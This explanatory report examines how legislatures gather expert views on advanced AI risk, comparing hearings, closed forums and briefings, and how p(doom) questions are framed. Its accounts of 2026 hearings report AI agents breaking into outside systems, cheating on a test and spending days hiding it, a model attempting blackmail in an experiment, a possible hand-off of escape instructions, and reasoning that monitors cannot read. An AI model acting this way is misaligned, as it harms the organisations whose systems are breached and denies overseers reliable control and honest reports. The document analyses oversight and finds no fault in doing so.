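# How legislatures gather expert views on advanced AI risk: formats, participants and probability questions

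## What legislators need to learn from experts about advanced AI

On 6 December 2023 Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the United States Senate, opened a private meeting on the long-term risks of AI by asking every participant for their "p(doom)", an informal term for a person's estimate of the probability that advanced AI ends in disaster. Schumer would not give his own, and people in the room told Axios that the participants' answers varied widely and that some declined to give one (*What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year*, 2023).

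A legislature that wants expert views on advanced AI has to decide how to hold the meeting, whom to invite and what to ask them. Schumer chose a closed forum, a private round-table discussion between legislators and many invited participants, rather than a hearing, a formal committee meeting that takes testimony for an official record, normally in public. *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023) notes that he had argued the "traditional approach of committee hearings" would not be enough. His guests included staff of the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI, an investor, and academics such as the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders instead announced a one-hour briefing for senators, an informal meeting that usually leaves no published transcript, with three researchers and critics of the industry as speakers. *Bernie Sanders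 convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (The Next Web, 2026) notes that no AI company was on the programme.

Demand for expert evidence on AI risk rose sharply in 2026. Over the summer OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their AI had broken into outside organisations' systems, and Google reported three more such cases in September (KTVU, *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*). On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic after four months, wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on whether AI systems behave as people intend, agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% (Reuters, *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn*, 2026).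 Within days dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action, with proposals that included a special session, a select committee on AI and a compulsory "kill switch". But *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) found little urgency among congressional leaders, and President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) found no common position on regulation either. In December, as Democrats prepared to take control of Congress, the Associated Press still could not name the core ideas that a final law might contain (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026).

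### Facts, forecasts, policy judgements and a record

Legislators want several different things from the experts they hear, and an expert can supply some of them much more reliably than others.

Facts about present systems are the most reliable. Anthropic's staff, for example, reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs, which are tests of a model's behaviour, and found that the company's model Claude had hacked three organisations. A committee can ask how the staff conducted that review, request the logs and have a second expert examine them. The people who built a system do not always know the relevant facts. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's models took over a German wiki for two months in 2026, no monitoring system caught it, and two outside researchers found it by searching the internet.

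Forecasts are harder because no log or document can settle them. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, his remarks to the December 2023 forum, Schumer (2023) raised the question of how many more breakthroughs "stand between us and super-intelligent AI". On such a question, a committee can get an expert's best estimate, the reasons for it and some indication of how sure the expert is.

Legislators also want judgements of policy options. At the first forum, in September 2023, Schumer asked everyone in the room whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and every participant raised a hand, as he told reporters in *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*. People who agree that government has a role may want entirely different laws, so the unanimity doesn't show which measures they would support. Judging a specific measure requires forecasting what it would do and deciding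 whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Schumer asked the December forum for one such forecast, whether other countries would follow if the United States slowed development. AI researchers have no more authority than anyone else on whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and legislators answer to voters for that decision.

Finally, a legislature needs a public record of expert statements that other experts can dispute, journalists can quote and later committees can build on. A private meeting can leave part of such a record. The Senate published participants' written statements under the title *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, and the Senate AI Working Group, the four senators who organised the forums, later issued a roadmap of the areas where they saw consensus.

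The question "How likely is it that AI causes a catastrophe?" combines facts, forecasts and value judgements. The answer depends on how well developers control their current systems, which is a matter of fact, and on how quickly the systems improve, which is a forecast. It also depends on what governments do, possibly including the bill that the committee is considering, so an expert who expects strict regulation may give a low number because of a law that does not yet exist. Experts must make a value judgement about which outcomes are bad enough to count as a catastrophe, and those who answer on the record know that their number may become a headline.

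Hubinger's remarks show why legislators should consider these elements separately. Financial Express reported in *‘AI could kill all humans’* that he put the risk of extinction within a decade at over 10% but said the risk from today's models remains low. These statements are compatible because the first is a forecast about systems that do not exist yet and the second describes current ones. A senator who heard only one of them would be either too alarmed about today's products or too relaxed about the next ten years.

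### The basic terms

**Artificial general intelligence (AGI)** is AI that matches people across most cognitive work, though definitions differ. Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*, reporting on the December 2023 forum, defines AGI as AI "smarter than the average human", which is a lower bar than matching a skilled professional in each field. In 2024, the Senate AI Working Group found no widespread agreement on what AGI is, and encouraged Senate committees to define it better and to characterise its likelihood and the size of its risks (quoted in Wasil and Durgin, 2024, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*).

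**Superintelligence** is AI that far surpasses people at essentially all cognitive work. In his opening statement, Schumer treated AGI and superintelligence as the same thing ("Artificial General Intelligence, or super-intelligent AI"). The distinction matters because an expert may think AGI is close and fairly manageable but superintelligence is distant and very dangerous.

**Loss of control** means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes. Bengio described one route to it in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2023. Developers give a system a goal that states or implies that it should preserve its own ability to act. If they specify the goal badly and the system is powerful enough to exploit the flaw, the consequences could be severe, and people may have few chances to get it right. Loss of control might not lead to extinction. Hindustan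 Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* includes the possibility that people gradually cede decisions to machines until they can no longer steer their own future. A person could also cause extinction without any loss of control, by using an obedient AI system to design a lethal virus.

**Existential catastrophe** means human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People often omit the second half of this definition in conversation. For example, Representative Don Beyer, whom Wasil and Durgin also quote, explained existential risk as "the end of humanity".

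There is no agreement on which event **P(doom)** refers to, by what date, or under what conditions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" may mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation.

### How the same beliefs produce different numbers

Suppose two experts have read the same papers, expect the same things from companies and governments, and assign the same probability to every possible outcome up to 2100. The figures in this table are invented for illustration.

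| Outcome by 2100 | Probability both experts give | Extinction | Loss of control | Existential catastrophe | "Really bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems escape control and humanity dies out | 3% | counts | counts | counts | counts |
| People misuse AI and humanity dies out | 1% | counts | | counts | counts |
| AI systems escape control for good, people survive | 6% | | counts | counts | counts |
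| A small group uses AI to impose a permanent tyranny | 4% | | | counts | counts |
| People misuse AI, millions die, society recovers | 8% | | | | counts |
| None of these | 78% | | | | |
| **Answer to the question** | | **4%** | **9%** | **14%** | **22%** |

Two experts who agree on how likely each outcome of advanced AI is can still give different answers when asked for their p(doom). One might say 4% because she takes "doom" to mean extinction, while the other says 22% because he takes it to mean any really bad outcome. A senator would reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the second expert is more than five times as worried as the first.

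The answer also depends on the period the question covers and on whether it assumes that AGI arrives. If the experts think that half of the extinction risk falls in the next ten years, the 4% becomes 2% for a question about the next decade. Axios glossed Schumer's question as the probability of AGI "being disastrous for humanity". One listener may take this to mean the chance of disaster whether or not AGI arrives, while another may assume that AGI arrives and estimate the chance of disaster after that. If both experts put the chance of AGI by 2100 at 70% and believe that the outcomes in the existential catastrophe column can only follow AGI, the answer is 14% on the first reading and 20% (14% divided by 70%) on the second. With a looser definition of AGI, one that they are 95% sure AI will meet by 2100, the answer on the second reading is about 15%.

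Several published estimates differ in this way. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% refers to the death of all humans within a decade. The Associated Press reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has spoken of a 1 in 4 chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", which has no date or clear boundary. At the New York City Council hearing in October 2026 where Coxon testified, "more likely than not" referred to humanity losing control, according to Gioino (2026), in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*. One person could hold both Hubinger's view and Amodei's without contradiction, so their figures do not show who is more pessimistic.

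Legislators could also make the reverse mistake and assume that experts who give the same total fear the same outcome. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that different scenarios with the same p(doom) lead to different outcomes for economic growth and welfare. An expert who puts 14% on extinction and 0% on the other outcomes would give the same total for existential catastrophe as the two in the table, but would fear something quite different.

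A better question can be read in fewer ways. Researchers who surveyed AI scientists in 2023 asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered that question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. This wording specifies the event reasonably well, but not the date by which it would happen.

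Some experts would disagree about AI risk even if they defined it the same way. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning who considers it effectively zero. But a committee can only identify such disagreements once it knows that its witnesses are talking about the same event.

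### Credence and measured frequency

Probabilities come from two different sources. One is a *measured frequency*, such as the 5% an insurer gets if it covered 100,000 cars last year and paid out for 5,000 accidents. Anyone with access to the files can repeat the count, and the insurer can use the result to set next year's premiums as long as roads and drivers stay much the same.

A woman might think there is a 70% chance that her brother will accept a job abroad. She has no record of many similar cases to count, so she weighs what she knows about him. He dislikes his present job, but his children are settled at school and he has turned down a similar offer before. Her 70% is a *credence*, a probability that expresses how strongly a person believes something. It can be well or badly informed, and she should revise it if he puts his flat up for sale.

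Every probability given for human extinction from AI is a credence, or degree of belief. It can't be calculated from past frequency because AI has never caused human extinction, and nobody would survive to record it if it did. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that other risk assessments can draw on historical records, while estimates of existential risk from AI rest on theoretical arguments, expert judgement and reasoning about unprecedented scenarios, with no standard method for turning these into a number.

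Legislators easily lose sight of this, since a percentage looks the same however a person arrived at it. Beyer argued that even a one in 1,000 chance of the end of humanity deserves attention, because events with those odds do happen, and "we see it with hurricanes and storms all the time". This is a sound argument against ignoring small probabilities. The comparison with storms is weaker when it comes to evidence, because meteorologists estimate the frequency of rare storms from long records, and there is no such record behind an estimate for AI.

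Some sceptics give the warnings little weight. A Washington Post editorial, quoted in The Week's *Will AI end humanity?*, argued that people who work closely with AI have no "special knowledge" of what machines that do not yet exist will become. One senior House Democrat told Solender that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The editorial is right that nobody has observed these systems, but some guesses about them can still be better than others. A researcher who tests safeguards every day knows how often they fail now and whether anyone has a plan for stronger systems, and both are relevant to a forecast. The House Democrat's view seems harder to defend, because it means discounting an alarming estimate before examining the reasons for it.

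Measured frequencies are part of the evidence. Anthropic counted three organisations affected by intrusions in its 141,000 runs, and further counts could show whether such intrusions become rarer as safeguards improve. To estimate the probability of catastrophe from these counts, an expert has to judge how systems with much greater capabilities will behave outside a test. Elicitation methods, which are planned procedures for drawing out such judgements, can make this step more careful and easier to inspect, but the result is still a credence.

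## Holding a public hearing

A committee that wants expert evidence on the public record usually holds a hearing. But each member has only a few minutes for questions, in front of cameras, and some witnesses have good reasons to be careful about what they say.

### The steps of a congressional hearing

In both chambers of the US Congress, a committee chair must normally announce a hearing's date, place and subject at least a week ahead. The notice for the House Homeland Security Committee's *The AI Security Landscape* (2026) gives these details for a subcommittee hearing on 4 June, whose title covers subjects from AI coding tools to critical infrastructure.

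Witnesses then submit written testimony, which the committee posts online. It can run to many pages, so it is the best place for evidence. One statement that the House Homeland Security Committee posted for the June hearing described a suspected China-linked group using AI agents against Asian technology firms and included a footnote for the claim.

The chair and the ranking member, who leads the minority party on the committee, speak first, and their statements can take a while. In Rev's *Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, a time-stamped transcript of a House hearing, one ranking member begins his statement nine minutes in, before any witness has spoken. The chair may then put the witnesses under oath, though many chairs don't.

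Each witness has about five minutes to summarise their written testimony. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, published the text of one such talk as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026). In roughly 900 words, he explained how companies plan to automate AI research, why people may stop noticing when AI systems misbehave, and what he wanted the government to do about it. The supporting detail had to go into the written testimony.

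Members then take turns questioning the witnesses, alternating between the parties. In the House, each member gets five minutes, including answers, so a member who talks for four minutes leaves the witness one minute to reply. Senate committees set their own limits.

After the hearing, members can send witnesses written questions, known as questions for the record, and the answers become part of the official record. This format suits technical matters well because witnesses can look things up, but a witness who answers late or vaguely faces no automatic penalty.

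Video of a hearing is usually available immediately, and press transcripts soon follow. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) includes a transcript of the June hearing and was published three days after it. The Government Publishing Office issues the official record, such as *Considering DHS's and CISA's Role in Securing Artificial Intelligence* (House Homeland Security Committee, 2023), often months after the hearing. A committee that plans to draft a bill soon after a hearing will probably have to work from the video and written testimony.

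### The duty to tell the truth and the power to compel attendance

A witness under oath commits perjury by wilfully saying something they don't believe about a material matter, meaning one that could influence the committee's work. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Even without an oath, a witness who knowingly makes a materially false statement in an "investigation or review" under a committee's authority commits a crime under section 1001 of title 18 of the United States Code, with the same maximum sentence in ordinary cases. That description clearly covers a hearing into a company's security breach but less clearly covers a general hearing on a proposed bill, so an oath makes more difference in a hearing on a bill.

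Neither law generally requires witnesses to volunteer information nobody has asked for. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked a businessman under oath whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. The man replied truthfully that his company had once had one, but didn't mention that he had also had one himself. The Supreme Court held that this was not perjury, because it was the lawyer's job to notice the evasion and ask again, which a committee member with thirty seconds left can't easily do.

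The law is even harder to enforce against forecasts. An expert who tells a committee that the chance of a catastrophe is 5% while believing it is 30% has lied, but a prosecutor would need evidence of that belief, such as an email giving the higher number.

Most witnesses testify by invitation. If a witness refuses, the committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to appear or to hand over documents. The committee's rules determine whether the chair can issue one alone or needs a vote or the ranking member's consent. Defying a subpoena is a crime that carries up to a year in prison, but the full chamber must vote to refer the case before the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute.

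The minority party can rarely call a public hearing. In August 2026, House Democrats wanted the heads of AI companies to testify under oath, but only Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, could make that happen (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). The Democrats instead sent OpenAI a letter, which requires no majority but which a company has no legal duty to answer. One question in the letter was whether a model had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints.

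### Geoffrey Hinton before the Canadian Senate

Other parliaments use much the same format with different timings. On 26 February 2026, the Canadian Senate's social affairs committee heard Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on the neural networks behind modern AI. The transcript records no oath (Senate of Canada, 2026), but Parliament can punish witnesses for contempt if they deliberately mislead a committee, whether sworn or not.

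The chair, Senator Rosemary Moodie, gave Hinton ten minutes for his opening statement, twice the usual time in American hearings. Hinton set aside two minutes for the risks and eight to explain how language models work, because he imagined many senators didn't really understand it. One senator told him later that she had followed "maybe half". After the statement, each senator had four minutes for questions and answers.

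In four exchanges, the senator asked about an existential threat or Hinton brought up AI taking over. The transcript has no time stamps, so the times below are estimates based on word counts at 150 words a minute.

| Senator and main question | Whole exchange | Part of the answer about extinction or AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Burey: what would superintelligence mean for Canadians? | 4 minutes | none |
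| Hay: how could government foster "maternal instincts" in AI? | 3¼ minutes | 50 seconds |
| Boudreau: where is the best international work on managing AI? | 2¾ minutes | 45 seconds |
| Moodie: how urgent is legislation, and what is Canada doing about the existential threat? | 2½ minutes | 40 seconds |

Burey said she would ask only about existential risks. She mentioned a research institute's view that superintelligence would lead to human extinction by default, and asked what it would mean for Canadians if companies succeeded in building it. But she also asked what kept Hinton up at night and what legislators should do. Hinton talked about engineered viruses, election interference and unemployment, and did not discuss superintelligence. Burey thanked him without following up, and the next senator began.

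He was much clearer when Moodie raised the existential threat later. He said that nobody knows how to solve it, and that if AI becomes more intelligent than people before anyone solves it, "I think we're toast". Moodie could return to the subject because she asked her own questions between the other senators' turns. A chair who reserves some time for this can ask about anything a witness has skipped.

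Hinton also told the committee that he was an amateur on policy, and he declined to answer a question about protecting Canadian data from the US government. Because those remarks are in the transcript, later readers can give his policy suggestions less weight than his account of how AI works.

### The Senate hearing of 30 September 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code. Senator Josh Hawley's subcommittee of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee examined the incident on 30 September in a hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Hawley said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had declined an invitation to testify.

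Besides Kokotajlo, the witnesses were Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation nonprofit METR; Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems; Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor; and Kurt Gaudette of the industrial cybersecurity firm Dragos. Painter testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Roughly 1,200 of the agents joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. The agents had also found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it.

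METR had sent two researchers to OpenAI for six days to study the incident, so the senators could get many of the facts from someone outside the company. But MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) notes that METR's investigation mainly covered 7 to 13 July and did not establish when OpenAI learned what its agents were doing. In a letter of 9 September, Hawley had accused the company of knowing about the behaviour and letting the tests continue. With Altman absent, the subcommittee had no OpenAI witness to answer the accusation.

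The timing made this harder. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Hawley's letter gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions. The hearing took place the day before that deadline. If Hawley had scheduled the hearing two weeks later, senators might have been able to ask Painter and the others whether OpenAI's replies were plausible.

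Some members followed up well by putting short questions to one named expert. Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hobbhahn how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn said, explaining that researchers had already seen reasoning in an OpenAI model that people could not fully understand. The next question was how anyone could monitor such systems. Hobbhahn said there was no reliable technical solution yet, and that training other models to translate would be "very brittle". The two answers took about a minute at most.

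Hawley spent much of his time arguing that developers should pay for the damage their AI systems cause. Ohm told the senators that state laws on negligence and defective products might already apply. He also urged them to consider strict liability, which does not require proof of fault, when AI agents injure people or damage critical infrastructure. Other senators debated whether China would slow down if the United States did. Senator Joni Ernst said it would not, while Gallego doubted that a government that restricts the internet so severely would let AI agents operate unchecked. None of the five witnesses was introduced as an expert on China, so this debate added little evidence. The hearing ended without agreement on next steps, according to Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*.

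### OpenAI's apology in Sydney

The Australian Parliament had more success getting OpenAI to appear. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public statistics on a portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI found out in August and told the government on 10 September by writing to a publicly listed email address.

Both houses of Australia's parliament set up the committee for its AI inquiry in August (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026, *From patchwork to playbook*), although AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026) describes it as a Senate inquiry. The committee called OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Neither planned to attend, though Anthropic asked for another date, according to *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia’s Senate inquiry on AI* (Stan, 2026). An Australian committee cannot practically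 enforce a summons against someone in California. For the hearing on 6 October, OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to Sydney, and two other Anthropic executives spoke by video link.

The companies gave evidence in sessions that KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* describes as public hearings. The sessions ran until the Friday of that week, and the Parliament posted video of them on YouTube.

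Kwon began with an apology. Under questioning, he said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted more facts first and because its staff had treated the breach as a technical matter to raise with technical counterparts. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. This was arguably the most useful thing the committee learned, because it means the government cannot rely on its own monitoring to count such incidents. Kwon said OpenAI would welcome a law requiring companies to report them.

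A public hearing also puts companies' promises on video, so journalists and others can hold them to what they said. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company had looked for unauthorised access to Australian government systems and found none, and that it would report any misaligned AI activity "within a matter of days, or sooner". Other answers were harder to use. Kwon said a "low double-digit percentage" of OpenAI's computing power goes into making its models behave as intended, which could mean 10% or 20%, and didn't define what counts.

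*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Kwon read a statement to reporters before testifying and took no questions, though he had to take them in the hearing. Near the end, Andrew Hastie, an opposition MP, asked him for a 60-second "elevator pitch" on the benefits of AI and of working with the AI giants, and Kwon spoke about scientific breakthroughs and climate change. Hastie could have used that minute to ask what the low double-digit percentage included.

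### What a careful witness volunteers

Kwon was answering for a failure the public already knew about, but company witnesses can choose their words more freely when the subject is a future risk. In June 2025, Jack Clark, who leads Anthropic's policy work, testified at a House hearing titled "Authoritarians and Algorithms: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) watched the video and commented on it in *Congress Asks Better Questions*.

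Clark volunteered in his opening statement that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a data center" could be built by late 2026 or early 2027, that winning the race against China would not be enough, and that the United States had to get safety right.

Clark was more guarded once the questions began. Representative Neal Dunn asked about an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer, and whether he should worry about AI using his own bank details against him. Clark said no, because Anthropic publishes such research. Dunn replied that he wasn't sure he felt "a lot better". Publishing a finding helps others study the problem but does not stop a model from blackmailing anyone. Dunn didn't ask about this and moved on to another experiment. Later a member asked whether some third-party testing should be compulsory. Clark thought it was too early, since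 companies and government first had to agree on the tests. That answer was vague, but a follow-up question about the date produced one the committee could check a year later. Clark said ideally within a year, before the powerful systems he expected arrived.

Members who raised superintelligence got little or no answer. Representative Jill Tokuda spoke about it at the end of her five minutes, after asking two other questions, and left no time for a reply. Representative Seth Moulton asked a witness, Mark Beall, what an international agreement on military AI should include. Beall started with missile systems and had just reached superintelligence when the time ran out.

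thezvi thinks that Clark held back on purpose, and that Anthropic knows the situation is worse than Congress realises and hides it as a strategy. The hearing can't establish what Anthropic knows, and Clark's opening warning fits awkwardly with the idea that he wanted to keep Congress calm. But the exchange on jobs supports part of the criticism. Amodei had already predicted in public that AI would automate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. When a member asked about employment, Clark talked about gathering data and about areas that AI would not affect soon. Beall, working under the same time limits, warned that people might become "unemployable". So the clock does not fully explain what Clark left out. His employer sells AI systems and has to deal with both parties in Congress, which gave him reasons for caution that Beall didn't have.

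A committee can reduce this problem by asking a company witness for specific information that the company has. A witness can answer "Are you worried?" with general reassurance, but it is much harder to be general in answering "Which of your safety tests did your latest model fail, and what did you do about it?" Section 1001 is also more likely to apply to a false answer to the second question, because that answer concerns a fact.

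### Making better use of question time

Suppose twelve members each have five minutes to question a panel of five witnesses, for an hour in total. If the members talk for half of it, each witness gets an average of six minutes to answer, usually in pieces of a minute or two on unrelated subjects. An expert might manage to say that loss of control is a serious risk but would struggle to give the reasons, and nobody would have time to test them.

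House rules also allow a committee to let selected members, or its staff, question a single witness for up to an hour in total, divided equally between the parties. A staff lawyer with thirty minutes can notice an evasion and ask again. But most members then get less time on camera, or none, so a chair may find it hard to persuade them to agree.

Members do perform for the cameras. At the June 2025 hearing, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a film clip to warn of a "rogue AI army", and thezvi found it excruciating. But Peter Wildeford, a policy analyst quoted in the same commentary, considered that hearing the most serious discussion of AGI that Congress had ever held. Public hearings can also inform voters, who can't learn from a meeting they never hear about. Hinton told the Canadian senators that politicians would keep yielding to pressure from technology companies until voters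 understood the dangers and pushed back.

Many members are also learning as they go. Representative Josh Brecheen, who chaired a House subcommittee, called one hearing "such an exploratory exercise for so many of us that are not experts", as Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* reported. Non-experts tend to need basic explanations, which take up much of a five-minute turn. Staff can cover the basics in a briefing beforehand, so members arrive with one short question for one witness and a follow-up in case the answer is vague. Members can send anything they don't get to, such as Tokuda's point about superintelligence, as a question for the record.

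## Holding a closed forum or a private briefing

Legislators who want more time with experts, or franker answers, can meet them in private. These meetings usually have no official record, and at the most famous one, most of the legislators were not allowed to ask questions.

### How the AI Insight Forums worked

Schumer hosted nine closed forums between 13 September and 6 December 2023 with another Democrat, Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The first was a general session, and the others covered topics such as copyright, elections, long-term risks and national security.

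The Senate AI Working Group went outside the committee system because AI does not fall within any one committee's remit. A hearing on AI in hiring informs the members of one committee, and a bill on AI weapons would go to another. The group therefore invited every senator and relevant staff. It also thought that experts from different fields were too often "siloed from one another", and wanted them to challenge each other in an "unvarnished discussion" moderated by the hosts. Committees would still hold hearings and write the bills.

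At the first forum, 22 guests met the senators in two sessions. Each guest had three minutes to speak on a topic of their choice, according to Fortune (2023), whose source asked for anonymity because of the forum's rules. These statements would have taken just over one of the six hours the hosts had set aside. Schumer asked questions, but the senators in the audience could not.

Later forums were shorter, and each had a theme. According to Miller, the hosts split several of them into two halves. At the eighth, for example, guests spent an hour on the risks of AI and an hour on ways to reduce them. This gave the discussion some structure, but the moderator still strongly influenced it. At the ninth forum, on national security, Schumer put his first few questions to Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, about developing AI for defence. Miller found that guests hardly discussed the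 dangers of spending more on military AI. In a hearing, any member who cared about those dangers could have used their own five minutes to raise them.

The hosts kept reporters out and published no transcript. The guests' written statements show what each of them believed and why, but not how they replied when somebody disagreed. Omaar (2023), an analyst at a technology think tank, submitted a statement to the eighth forum. The statement's cover calls the event both a "briefing" and a "hearing", and the second label could lead a reader to look for a transcript that was never published.

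The public has to rely on what participants chose to reveal about the discussion itself. Zuckerberg released his prepared remarks after the first forum (Tech Brew, 2023). *Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword* (Edgerton, 2023) relies on another person in the room for Musk's warning about risks to civilisation. Miller pieced together accounts of the later forums from interviews and asked guests to send any material they had.

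### Attendance and speaking time

More than 65 senators attended the first forum, where the guests included Musk, Zuckerberg and Altman. VentureBeat reported that about 20 senators and 60 staff attended at least part of the second. The eighth was the only forum devoted to catastrophic risks. Two senators, Tammy Baldwin and Alex Padilla, joined the four hosts there, according to Miller's list, which includes anyone who came for part of it. Five senators joined the hosts for the national security forum later that day.

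So at most six of the 100 senators heard the experts discuss whether AI might cause a catastrophe. Many congressional staff also came, which made the room unusually crowded. Their attendance was worthwhile because staff draft most legislation. But senators who stayed away had only an assistant's notes and could not look up the exchange later.

The eighth forum had 17 guests and lasted two hours. If no senator had spoken at all, each guest would have had about seven minutes:

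120 minutes ÷ 17 guests ≈ 7 minutes per guest

If Schumer's opening remarks and the senators' questions took half an hour, each guest had a little over five minutes to cover both the risks and the remedies. A hearing witness gets about that long for an opening statement alone. Six guests would have had 20 minutes each in the same two hours, or 15 after the half hour of remarks and questions.

The time was probably not shared equally either. The fourth forum allowed two hours for 16 guests. Dominique Harrison, a racial equity consultant who wanted to say more about how lending algorithms treat communities of colour, told Tech Policy Press that "there just wasn't enough time for me to raise my hand again". Several attendees said that Hoan Ton-That, the chief executive of the facial recognition company Clearview AI, spoke a notable amount. Miller attributes this partly to the subject and partly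 to the format, which let people speak more freely than they could at a hearing. A moderator who wants a free discussion may still need to track who has spoken.

The hosts invited so many people because they wanted every forum to include companies that build AI, companies that use it, academics, unions and civil rights groups. More than 150 experts took part in the series. This format works for finding out which groups object to what. It is a poor way to examine an argument about loss of control, because an expert needs several minutes to set out the argument and others need several more to criticize it.

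### The dispute over secrecy

Senator Elizabeth Warren attended the first forum and objected to it. She told reporters she didn't understand why "the press has been barred from this meeting", Michigan Public (2023) reported. She also accused technology billionaires of wanting to lobby Congress "behind closed doors with no questions asked". She complained that senators couldn't argue among themselves, telling Raw Story, "There's no interaction. No bumping against each other on any of these issues."

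Hawley refused to attend. The Washington Times (2023) quoted him comparing the event to "a giant cocktail party" for the industry. He wanted the executives to testify under oath. Without an oath, they could not commit perjury, and section 1001 probably didn't apply either, because the four hosts were not acting as a committee.

Schumer defended the decision by citing the need to hear from experts on a highly technical subject, according to another Fortune report (2023). That explains why experts were invited, but not why reporters were kept out. The Working Group's hope that experts would challenge each other more openly is a better reason for closing the forums. Many participants were pleased. Senator Cory Booker called the first forum a "thoughtful conversation". Evan Smith, the head of a supply chain company, told VentureBeat that the second was constructive and in good faith. Suresh Venkatasubramanian,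 a computer scientist at Brown University, agreed that the mood was positive but wished the guests had spent more time on specific regulatory frameworks.

None of this shows that closing the doors made people more candid. Engadget's *AI tech leaders make all the right noises* contrasted the muted tone of the first forum with the bombast of public hearings, but an executive can be polite and still leave out everything that might embarrass the company. Russell said after the eighth forum that the participants who put the risk of disaster at zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in the matter. If he was right, privacy had not removed the financial incentive to play down the risk. Guests spoke in front of competitors, senators and dozens of staff, some of whom would talk to journalists within hours. A much smaller meeting might well produce franker answers.

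Warren's complaint about questions is harder to answer than her complaint about the press, because the hosts could have kept the meeting closed and still let senators ask questions, perhaps by taking them in writing and choosing a few from each party. Her complaint about the press involves a real trade-off, but the hosts could have eased it by having staff summarize the main arguments without attribution and letting the guests correct the draft before publication. People who missed the meeting would then at least have known which claims the guests had disputed.

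A lack of records also makes it hard for new legislators to catch up. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* points out that many of the advances senators learned about in those meetings are now obsolete. A senator elected since then can check whether the experts' expectations turned out to be right only where the experts had put them in writing.

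### The House round table of April 2026

Legislators can also hold an informal discussion without keeping it secret. On 16 April 2026, a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a round table on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power" with AI executives, academics and people who use AI in large companies. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report republished by the Office of Rep. Dave Min, quotes members and guests by name.

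The members raised many subjects. James Walkinshaw worried about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, and William Timmons asked about pornographic deepfakes. John McGuire feared that an AI system might refuse to let the military use lethal force. Yassamin Ansari spoke about the war with Iran, energy and the climate. Eric Burlison asked what congressional districts could do to attract AI companies. The informal setting gave members more freedom to choose their subjects, and they covered about as many as they would have at a hearing.

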